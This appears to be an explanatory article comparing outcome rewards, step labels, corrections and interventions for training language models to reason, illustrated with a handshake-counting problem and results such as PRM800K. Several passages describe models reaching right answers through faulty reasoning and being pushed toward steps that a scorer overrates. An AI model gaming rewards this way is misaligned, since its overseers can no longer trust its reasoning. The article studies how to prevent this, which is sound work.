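# Training AI models on corrected near misses instead of final-answer labels

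## The kinds of feedback a model can be trained on

Developers first train large language models to predict text, then train them further to carry out particular tasks. For mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers, this further training usually rewards final results. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that such a reward doesn't show how a failed attempt should change. A mathematics teacher, by contrast, usually finds the line where the work went wrong and writes in what should have been there.

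Several groups of researchers now train models on this fuller kind of feedback, but it is still an open question whether the resulting reasoning and judgement carry over to new cases better than what outcome rewards produce. Researchers also define their terms differently. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as a reward for the quality of each intermediate step, whereas Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also count training on human-written solutions as process-based. A small counting problem shows how the kinds of feedback differ.

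### Four people shake hands

Four people meet, and each shakes hands once with every other. How many handshakes take place? A learner writes:

1. Each person shakes hands with 3 others.
2. There are 4 people, and 4 × 3 = 12.
3. So there are 12 handshakes.

The right answer is 6. Steps 1 and 2 are true, but step 3 is wrong because its total of 12 includes every handshake twice, once for each person in it. Step 3 is therefore the first error, the earliest step that is wrong given the steps before it. A failed attempt like this one, correct except for one or a few identifiable errors, is a near miss. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used the phrase in a related sense in early work on machine learning. A trainer can respond to a near miss in at least four ways.

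| Kind of feedback | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Outcome label | "Wrong." |
| Step label | Steps 1 and 2 are right; step 3 is wrong. |
| Correction | Steps 1 and 2 stand. Step 3 becomes: "12 counts each handshake twice, so there are 12 ÷ 2 = 6." |
| Intervention | Steps 1 and 2 stand, followed by: "12 counts each handshake twice." The learner carries on from there. |

Many different faults could produce the same outcome label. The learner may have misread the question, multiplied badly or counted double, and working out which step to blame from the final mark alone is a hard problem known as credit assignment. The step label narrows the search to step 3, but the learner still has to find a replacement, and subtracting 4 would look as reasonable as halving. In *InT*, a method of training on interventions, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to step scores in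 general, that penalising a bad step does not ensure that a better one replaces it.

A correction supplies a better step and keeps the sound part of the work. An intervention supplies that step at the point of error and leaves the learner to finish the rest. Yang and colleagues discard any intervention that contains the final answer, so that the model learns to complete the solution instead of memorising its last line. Their rule would allow the remark about double counting but exclude "so there are 6".

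All of these except the outcome label require somebody to find the faulty step, which is harder than the handshake example suggests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) defines the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim, and exempts honest exploration. Under this definition, a learner makes no error by trying 4 × 3, then dropping it after testing the method on two people and getting 2 handshakes instead of 1. Physicists and a pair of debating AI models each used written rules to mark up solutions to hard physics questions. Where both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51% of the time.

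### A right answer from a wrong rule

Suppose a second learner believes in a different rule: one handshake per person. This rule gives the correct count for three people but not for four, because the true count for n people is n(n − 1)/2, which equals n only when n is 3 (leaving aside an empty room).

On the three-person problem, the first learner repeats the double count, gets 3 × 2 = 6, and receives the label "wrong". The second learner receives "right". Training on these labels would weaken the first learner's method, which needs only a division by two to be correct, and strengthen the second learner's useless rule.

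Language models regularly produce answers of this sort. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined right answers with unsound reasoning from a small model trained on outcome rewards, and sorted the faults into six types. The handshake rule resembles their "numerical coincidence", which they illustrate with someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s and correctly gets 1/4. Another type is generalising from a few cases, where the model tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and treats the pattern it finds as universal. In the most common type, the model skipped a condition that an operation requires, such as checking that x is not zero before dividing by it, and still reached the right answer.

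Larger models also make reasoning errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. This count is strict because it includes false claims even if no later step depends on them. Training on outcome labels would have rewarded all 24 solutions.

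This does more harm when bad reasoning can easily reach a correct answer. Multiple-choice questions are especially vulnerable because they have few options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) calls the result "spurious rewards" and finds that adding wrong options and making them more tempting both reduce the problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential comparison of step labels with outcome labels, identifies such false positives as the main weakness of final-answer checking, though it says its own mathematics dataset probably exaggerates them.

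### How feedback changes the model

A model in training is a policy: a rule that gives a probability to each possible next word, given the problem and the words so far. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) Writing π for the policy, the probability of a whole attempt is a product:

π(attempt | problem) = π(word 1 | problem) × π(word 2 | problem, word 1) × …

One complete attempt, sampled word by word from these probabilities, is a rollout.

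Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change the policy. The trainer supplies a text, and training adjusts the model to increase the sum of log π(word | problem, words so far) over the words in that text. The text can be a textbook solution, a stronger model's answer or the corrected version of a near miss.

In outcome-reward training the model writes the text itself, and a check of the result decides whether to make that text more or less likely. The size and direction of the change come from the advantage, which measures how much better or worse than expected an attempt turned out. A common method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, takes its expectation from other rollouts of the same problem. If r is a rollout's reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then

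advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model attempts the handshake problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every word in it. In the near miss, the true sentence "each person shakes hands with 3 others" therefore receives the same −0.6 as the false conclusion. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) aims to reduce this waste by giving harder problems more rollouts.

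Supervised fine-tuning and outcome-reward training are more similar than they look. Yang and colleagues write both as one update, in which the reward scales how strongly the model is pushed towards a text. In fine-tuning, the texts come from a stored collection and every reward is 1. The two methods therefore differ mainly in who wrote the text and whether failures count.

The reward can come from a program that checks answers or from a separate reward model that developers train. An outcome reward model scores a whole attempt, and a process reward model scores each step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sums up what a process reward model evaluates with the question "Are the reasoning steps sound?" Such a model therefore produces step labels but does not write corrections.

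Researchers also distinguish training data by who wrote it. On-policy data is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data comes from somewhere else. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning on-policy from outcome rewards to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result of each game but not which moves mattered. It compares learning off-policy from an expert to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a beginner seldom reaches. A model that has only seen flawless solutions has had no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Corrected near misses fall between the two, since the model wrote the sound part and something else may have written the correction. Lambert observes that some researchers call data on-policy even when an earlier version of the same model produced it.

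Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the word probabilities of another, the teacher. In its on-policy form the student writes the attempt and the teacher's probabilities grade each word of it. This gives the chess player a coach who comments on every move, but it requires a better player to do the coaching. Self-distillation removes that requirement by letting the same model play both parts. As teacher, the model sees some feedback on the attempt; as student, it does not. Each word then has its own advantage:

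advantage of a word = log π(word | problem, feedback, words so far) − log π(word | problem, words so far).

With "12 counts each handshake twice" in its context, the model should become much less likely to write "So there are 12 handshakes", which makes the advantage at that step strongly negative. Steps 1 and 2 should stay about as likely as before. Real models may not behave this neatly, so this needs to be tested experimentally.

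### Choosing the examples and enriching the feedback

The claim that near misses make good training material can be about which attempts a model learns from or about how much feedback it gets on each one. A trainer could vary these separately, for example by marking thousands of near misses "wrong" with no further comment, or by writing a careful correction for an attempt with hardly a sound line in it. If a model trained on corrected near misses beats one trained on outcome labels for ordinary problems, either the choice of attempts or the more detailed feedback could explain the result. Near misses come from problems the model can almost solve, and practice on those might help whatever the feedback.

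Telling these apart requires holding the problems fixed and varying only the feedback. Kara and Ersoy (2026) come close to this in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They selected 282 training problems that a small model solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts, and trained the model on them in three ways. One used a pass-or-fail reward under GRPO. The other two used self-distillation, either from a reference solution (a known correct solution, available only in training) or from a critique that copied the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty ones. The critique did best. Its lead over the reference solution is better evidence about feedback than its lead over GRPO, because the GRPO runs also used a different training method and eight rollouts per problem instead of one.

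Their examples also show that the two factors are hard to separate completely. When an attempt was unpromising from its first lines, the model critiquing it wrote an entirely new solution, and the training signal resembled the one from the reference solution. A correction has to keep some sound part of the original attempt, so this richer feedback is only available for attempts that are already partly right.

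### Three meanings of "generalises better"

Advocates of richer feedback often say that it generalises better than outcome rewards. The most modest version of this claim is that a model trained on corrected near misses should solve more unseen problems of the same kind than a model trained on outcome labels for the same training problems.

Evaluations differ in how new their test problems are. Adhinarta and colleagues found that one prominent coding result came from an evaluation that reused the training problems and held back only some of the tests for each. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built programming problems at increasing distances from each training example: the same problem in another programming language, the same problem with a new story, a different problem from the same family, and an unrelated problem. For the handshake problem, a new story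 would be four teams that each play one another once, and a different problem from the same family might ask for the number of diagonals in a hexagon. A worked solution can help a model on close problems but hurt it on more distant ones. With a worked solution to the matching original problem in its prompt, a model solved 63% of the problems with a new story. It solved only 17% of the different problems from the same family, compared with 24% when it had no example.

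A stronger claim is that the benefit extends to other fields. A model trained on corrected mathematics would then do better in chemistry or law than one trained on mathematics with outcome labels, or would at least lose less of its existing ability in those fields. Judgement about conduct also counts as another field when the training consisted of problems with answer keys. The test is to train a model in one field and measure its performance in the others. A gain in the training field is not evidence for or against the claim.

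The remaining claim is that after training on corrections, fewer of a model's correct answers should rest on faulty steps. The second handshake learner fails this test on the three-person problem but passes every test of accuracy. Uesato and colleagues measured wrong answers and faulty reasoning separately on grade-school word problems. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one that learned to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among their right answers, however, human raters found faulty reasoning in 19.8% for the first model and 11.4% for the second. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed, and the two models' ranges overlap depending on how one counts the raters' objections.

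Later work also found that outcome rewards can raise accuracy without making the reasoning sounder. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that, in models that reason about both images and text, outcome rewards raised the share of correct answers but left unchanged the share that were both correct and supported by the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at successive points, forced an answer, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. When they trained a small model with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, its answers came to depend less on its reasoning in 19 of them. In most of the other tasks, accuracy rose by more than 50 points, which suggests that outcome rewards improve the reasoning when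 the model cannot get the answer without it.

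## What the location of an error adds to a pass-or-fail mark

Suppose only one of a model's eight attempts at a problem succeeds. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives every word of the successful attempt an advantage of 7/8 and every word of the failed attempts an advantage of −1/8, including the words in correct steps.

Penalising sound steps in this way does less damage than it seems to, because similar steps appear in several attempts and their advantages add up. If all eight attempts contain the sentence "each person shakes hands with 3 others", it gets one advantage of +7/8 and seven of −1/8, which roughly cancel. A sound step that appears in the success and three failures ends up with +1/2, and a false step that appears in the other four failures ends up with −1/2. Comparing attempts can therefore solve the credit assignment problem without anyone marking individual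 steps, but it relies on luck averaging out. A sound step that happens to appear only in two of the failures ends up with −1/4, and training discourages it until later samples correct the mistake.

Averaging also works only if at least one attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in eight will still fail all eight attempts about 34% of the time, and a model that succeeds one time in a hundred will do so about 92% of the time. The model learns nothing from such a group, even if all eight attempts are near misses. Step labels could still separate the correct early steps of each attempt from the faulty later ones, so they are most useful on problems that the model can almost never solve.

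### Counting the bits

Information theory offers a rough measure of how much a label could teach. The information in a label, counted in bits, is the average of log₂(1/probability) over the values it can take. For a pass-or-fail mark with a success rate of 1 in 8, that is

(1/8) × log₂ 8 + (7/8) × log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.54 bits.

A pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit of information on average, when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, it carries only 0.08 bits. If a failed attempt has 100 steps and one error, equally likely to be at any step, the error's location carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the mark carries at a 1% success rate.

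A label that carries more bits is not necessarily more useful, because the count measures only how unpredictable the label is. The number of commas in each attempt would also carry several bits. Mistakes by the marker reduce the useful information further. If a marker names the right step half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random, the label carries only about 2.3 bits about where the error is. Such mistakes are a realistic worry, given how often the physicists and debating AI models in the previous section disagreed.

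A model may also learn more about the steps from many final marks than the half a bit in each mark suggests. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that outcome rewards can force a model's written reasoning to contain information about which steps are correct. This requires that the model cannot tell the outcome before it reasons, that training makes its verdicts accurate, and that the correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome. The last condition usually holds in mathematics, but it fails for the learner who counts one handshake per person and still gets the right total for a group of three.

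### Recovering step rewards from totals

With enough varied attempts, a trainer may be able to reconstruct step rewards from final results alone. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie worked out when this is possible in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They describe an attempt as a sequence of H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a and earns a reward r. The rewards add up to a total R between 0 and 1. Two datasets can record the same attempts:

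- Process supervision: s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H
- Outcome supervision: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R

The trainer estimates the missing rewards by regression. Each candidate reward function assigns a reward to every state and action, and the trainer picks the one that minimises the sum of (predicted total − R)² over half of the attempts. The trainer then labels the other half with the estimated rewards and runs any algorithm that needs step rewards.

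This is like working out menu prices from restaurant bills. If soup and bread cost 7, soup and tea cost 6, and bread and tea cost 5, then soup costs 4, bread 3 and tea 2. If customers always order soup and bread together, the bills aren't enough to work out their separate prices, but this matters only to a customer who wants one without the other.

The method therefore depends on how well the stored attempts cover what a newly trained policy will do. Trajectory coverage is the largest ratio, over all possible attempts, between the new policy's probability of producing an attempt and the old policy's. State-action coverage, written C_sa, is the same ratio for single steps, based on each policy's probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action there. For example, an attempt might consist of 20 choices between two actions, with a state that records only how many choices have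 been made. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first action, trajectory coverage is 2²⁰, about a million, while state-action coverage is 2.

A simple analysis of regression on totals would depend on the ratio for whole attempts. The paper's Theorem 1 needs only the ratio for single steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

|estimated J(π) − true J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × log(M/δ) ÷ N).

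- J(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns.
- H is the number of steps in an attempt.
- C_sa is the state-action coverage of π by the old policy.
- M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one.
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
- N is the number of stored attempts.
- The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The proof has to rule out the possibility that errors in the estimated step rewards cancel in the old attempts but add up in the new ones. It relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state does not depend on how the attempt got there. Attempts that pass through a frequently visited state therefore combine many different beginnings with many different endings. If the errors in the beginnings varied much, the errors in the totals would vary too, but the regression has already made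 the errors in the totals small. So the accumulated error at a frequently visited state is nearly the same whichever route led to it, and a new policy that combines familiar steps cannot build up a large error.

Trainers can also estimate step rewards by sampling several continuations from a step and counting how many succeed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that it matters which quantity trainers then use as the reward. The Q-function of a policy μ is the average reward still to come if the learner takes a given action now and follows μ afterwards. The advantage function is the Q-function minus the average reward still to come if μ also chooses the current action.

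The counterexample has two steps. The learner first goes left or right, which earns nothing. The second step earns 1 or 0 on the left and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The policy μ goes left and would choose the worse second action on either side. The table compares the two routes when the learner takes the better second action.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
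| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses a third of a point, because the sum includes the half point available on the right twice, once for going there and once for the second step. Advantages avoid this double counting. For any policy π, they add up on average to J(π) − J(μ), and since J(μ) is a constant, the best policy stays the same however poor μ is.

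### What "no harder" leaves open

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H, the number of steps. Those factors can be large. For a fixed accuracy and coverage, the bound in Theorem 1 on the number of attempts grows with H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 would multiply it by 1,000. The number actually needed may be lower, since this is an upper bound. The guarantees for one of their outcome-based algorithms and an existing algorithm for step rewards also differed by a factor of H³, and they left open whether a better proof could remove it.

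The result is about what a dataset contains, and a given training method may extract much less. The paper suggests that any advantage of process supervision seen in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms. Even if so, step labels could still help everyone who uses those algorithms.

Language models pose a more serious problem for the theorem. When a model writes word by word, its state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole attempt. The paper acknowledges that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. In the example with 20 choices, C_sa would rise from 2 to about a million. The favourable bound holds only if many different texts can count as the same state, for instance because they establish the same equations.

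The theorem assumes that step rewards add up, which also limits what it can show about reasoning. A final-answer check satisfies this assumption if every step except the last earns zero, but then the recovered rewards don't show whether the earlier steps were sound. Giving a point for each correct step creates a different problem. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step solution in which each step is 99% likely to be correct. Such a solution earns 99 points on average, but it is entirely correct only 37% of the time.

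### When outcomes say little about early steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie studied stored attempts. With Fan Chen, they then studied learners that generate new attempts as they train (Chen et al., 2025, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*). They found that outcomes are again almost as good as step rewards, provided that some single distribution over states and actions covers every policy under consideration reasonably well. They also constructed a two-step problem, with rewards that depend on d unknown parameters, in which outcomes are far worse. A learner with step rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy, whereas a learner with only total rewards needs a number that grows exponentially with d. So even when an attempt is very short, its total reward may not show which step earned it.

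Emadi finds an exponential cost that grows with the number of steps. The calculation asks how many pass-or-fail marks a trainer needs to tell whether a particular step was sound or faulty, when H − t steps follow it. Later steps blur the difference, because a model sometimes recovers from a bad start and sometimes spoils a good one. Let Δ² measure how far apart the two cases are just after the step, and let η, a number below 1, be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. To keep the combined probability of the two kinds of mistake (calling a sound step faulty, or a faulty step sound) at or below ε, the trainer needs at least

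n ≥ (1 − ε)² ÷ (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

attempts. With Δ² = 0.1 and 50 steps still to come, this is roughly 2,000 attempts if η is 0.9, but more than 400 million if η is 0.7 and ε is 0.1. Checking the work halfway would bring the second figure down to about 60,000, because the difference then has to survive only 25 steps.

Nobody knows which of these values is realistic for a language model. Emadi confirmed the decay on artificial chains built to have a chosen η, and lists estimating η from data as future work. The language model experiments tested other predictions, including how much extra rollouts help. On grade-school mathematics problems, 16 rollouts per problem reduced the uncertainty only as much as about 2.2 independent ones would have, because their outcomes were correlated. Separate samples from a fixed model on one problem should be independent, so the correlation probably arises because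 some problems are easier than others. If so, extra rollouts still make the estimate for each problem more precise but add little to what the trainer learns about problems in general.

Emadi's bound appears to contradict Theorem 1. Emadi explains this by saying that coverage gets exponentially worse with the number of steps, but the bound does not require that. One of Emadi's examples has three states (on track, minor error and fatal error), and each state leads to every state at least a tenth of the time. So after the first step, no new policy could visit any state more than ten times as often as the old one did.

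A better explanation is that one result concerns detecting the effect of a faulty step, while the other concerns estimating total reward. For pass-or-fail marks, the surviving difference is (p₀ − p₁)² ÷ (p₁(1 − p₁)), where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates after a sound and a faulty step. With η = 0.7 and 50 steps to come, the bound limits the gap between them to about 0.002 percentage points. Detecting such a small effect takes an enormous number of attempts, but a policy that never finds it loses almost no accuracy. Theorem 1 guarantees only that the estimated total reward will be close to the true one, so it can hold even when the trainer misses such effects.

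The early error can still matter. Emadi's calculation holds the later steps fixed, but as training makes them more reliable, the early step may start to determine the outcome. Someone may also need the reasoning itself to be right, as a reader of a proof does. Outcome labels are weakest in that case, because the faulty step barely changes how often the answer is correct.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), studies how to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a piece of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo argues that for reasoning of n steps, outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels, or about 7 times as many for 20 steps and 22 times as many for 100. The advantage of step labels disappears unless models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps. Guo points out that this gap fits within the polynomial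 factors that Theorem 1 leaves open, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n.

The thesis's main theorem does not by itself establish a gap of n/ln n, because its two error bounds differ only in a logarithm. Guo's measurement is more useful. On competition mathematics problems with solutions averaging 14.3 steps, outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples to reach the same verifier error. The n/ln n formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels. One benchmark cannot establish how the ratio grows with solution length, but a factor of about five is large enough to matter when labels are expensive.

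All these results compare ways of marking attempts the model has already written, but a correction can add a step that none of those attempts contains. Suppose a model thinks of halving the handshake count once in 10,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts will contain that step less than 0.1% of the time. Marking the errors in the other attempts, however precisely, does not add the step, but one correction does. The correction improves what the theorems call coverage, which they take as given when comparing step rewards with outcome rewards. Corrections could therefore remain valuable even if step labels turned out to be nearly redundant in theory.

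## Human labels on each step of a solution

Even a modest training run produces far more attempts than people can mark step by step, so developers have people mark a sample, then train a process reward model to predict the marks people would give the rest. Developers can use this reward model to choose among finished solutions or to train the model that writes them. Most of the early evidence for step labels comes from choosing among solutions.

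### From marks to a score

Written solutions don't divide naturally into steps, so developers usually treat each line as one. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a team at OpenAI briefly fine-tuned its solver on correct solutions only to make it put one step on each line. Labellers read each solution from the top and marked each step as positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no real progress) or negative, stopping at the first negative step.

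After the first error, it is unclear what makes a step "correct". If the learner who counted 12 handshakes continues with "at 5 seconds each, they take a minute in total", the multiplication is right but the conclusion is false. Stopping at the first error also keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple, because both kinds of label show that a failed solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the position of the first one.

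The scorer is itself a language model with a modified output. After each step it gives a probability r that the step is correct, and training ignores what it outputs anywhere else, as Lambert explains. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the usual training objective. For a solution whose first error is at step j, training increases

log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log rⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − rⱼ).

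This is the log of the probability the scorer assigns to step j being the first error. If a scorer gives the three steps of the handshake near miss 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, that probability is 0.98 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.10), or about 0.84, and training moves it closer to 1. For a solution without errors, training increases the sum of log r over all the steps.

To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. They can multiply the scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct, or take the minimum, which is the score of the worst step. For the handshake near miss, the product is about 0.09 and the minimum is 0.10. The two rules differ more on long solutions. With every step scored at 0.98, the product is 0.90 for a 5-step solution and 0.55 for a 30-step one, while the minimum is 0.98 for both. The OpenAI team found that the choice hardly mattered for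 picking solutions, with 78.2% correct answers using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

### Choosing solutions and training the solver

A scorer can be good at selecting solutions and still fail as a training reward. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the scorer picks one. This doesn't change the model, so the scorer rates only solutions that the model would have written anyway. When developers use the scores as a training reward instead, each update makes high-scoring text more likely. This pushes the model toward whatever the scorer overrates, including steps that only look sound.

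People often confuse using step labels to train a scorer with using them to train the solver. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, described training a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". In the experiments, however, the team used the step labels only to train the scorer. They deliberately left the solver alone and called training it a natural next step.

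### Similar accuracy, sounder reasoning

Uesato and colleagues had tested both uses about six months earlier, with 70-billion-parameter solvers on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. As the first section described, learning from final answers alone gave about the same accuracy as imitating human-written solutions, but the reasoning was less sound.

They then trained two scorers. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Because this dataset was small, the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model. They sampled 96 solutions per problem from each solver and used a scorer to help choose among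 them.

| How the solver learned | Labels behind the scorer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then training on the scores | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then training on the scores | Step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

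The paper's headline result, a fall in faulty reasoning among right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%, doesn't measure the effect of step labels. The 14.0% came from an earlier and much larger model that other researchers had only prompted with examples, and the 3.4% came from a solver whose scorer had learned from outcome labels. The fall from 12.4% to 3.5% is a fairer comparison because both solvers started from the same model, but most of that fall came from imitating human-written solutions. Swapping the outcome reward model for the process reward model accounts for only the fall from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty from disagreements between raters.

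The difference is small partly because the outcome reward model had largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a reward model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this finding may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

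The solver's single most likely answer, taken without any selection, shows what the scorers contributed as training rewards. After imitating human solutions, the solver got 41.1% of these answers wrong. Further training reduced this to 35.0% when the reward was a check of the final answer, 34.4% when it came from the process reward model, and 31.2% when it came from the outcome reward model. So as a reward, the step labels did little better than checking the answer. Because so few solutions were labelled, this is weak evidence against step labels in general.

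The solvers have similar accuracy, but the quality of their reasoning differs a lot. About one in eight correct answers from the solver trained on final answers had a mistake in the explanation, compared with about one in thirty from the best imitator. An experiment on corrections that reports only accuracy could therefore miss their main benefit.

The sounder reasoning didn't lead to better answers on less familiar problems. Uesato and colleagues gave six of their systems the pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. All six got between 63% and 68% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback. The researchers didn't check the reasoning on these questions, so it may still have been sounder.

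### 800,000 marks on competition problems

The OpenAI team suspected that step labels needed a larger trial. It collected about 800,000 of them, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, and released them as a dataset called PRM800K. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. To have enough problems for training, the team moved 4,500 of the official test questions into the training set and kept the other 500 for testing.

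The conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that the process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time when choosing from 1,860 solutions per test problem. The outcome reward model reached 72.4%, and majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, reached 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. However, the outcome reward model was trained on over ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process reward model was trained on human-labelled solutions, mostly incorrect ones that the team had selected.

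A second experiment removed this difference. The team used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained much smaller scorers on identical solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

- the position of the first error, according to the large model;
- a single mark for whether the large model found any error;
- a single mark for whether the final answer was right.

Scorers trained on the position of the error were best at choosing solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on the large model's single mark for each solution came next, and those trained on a check of the final answer came last. The gap between the first two is good evidence that the location of an error helps a scorer learn, because the same judge examined the same solutions and the labels differed only in whether they located the error. The theoretical results in the previous section do not rule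 out such a gain. The gap between the last two reflects the large model's ability to reject some solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

These results may also explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. In the small-scale experiment, a little step labelling worked about as well as a lot of outcome labelling, and the advantage of step labels became clear when both datasets were large.

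The team also tested its large scorers on exams in other subjects. These exams were too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer from 100 attempts.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
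| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

A scorer trained on marks on mathematics solutions thus made better choices in chemistry and physics too, while the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. The samples are small, and the scorer's lead over the outcome reward model in physics is only four questions. The exams also test transfer only in the scorer. The solver was the same in every column, so the results don't show whether training a solver on step labels would make it better at chemistry.

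### When better error-finding doesn't mean better selection

Later researchers used PRM800K with other solvers and found less benefit. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on the human labels and had it choose among eight solutions from a small mathematics model. Across seven sets of problems, its choices were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for majority voting.

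The same scorer was much better than the others at finding mistakes. On a benchmark where the task is to find the first error in a solution or confirm that there is none, it scored 56.5 out of 100. A scorer trained on three times as many solutions with automatic labels scored 40.1. Every human label came from the easier MATH problems, yet the lead was largest on olympiad problems, so human step labels transferred well to harder mathematics, at least for spotting errors.

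Zhang and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that best-of-N tests grade only the final answer. If a solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, a scorer that correctly rejects it may lose a point. The number of candidates also matters, because majority voting is hard to beat with only eight. The OpenAI team's largest gains came from searching through hundreds.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained one scorer on PRM800K with its human labels and another on the same solutions without labels, using a language model's own judgement of each step. When choosing among eight solutions, the scorer trained with human labels was right 60.0% of the time and the other 60.1%. Always choosing a correct solution where one existed would have given 69.1%, so there was room for one scorer to do better than the other. Human labels may add little to selection when the underlying model can already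 judge the steps well.

### Labelling the most convincing failures

The choice of which solutions to label mattered a great deal. The OpenAI team reasoned that people learn little from marking obvious blunders, so it looked for solutions that its current process reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The reward model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. The team collected most of PRM800K in ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds and showing labellers the most convincing failures from each new batch. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase were correct, but 74% of the labelled steps were.

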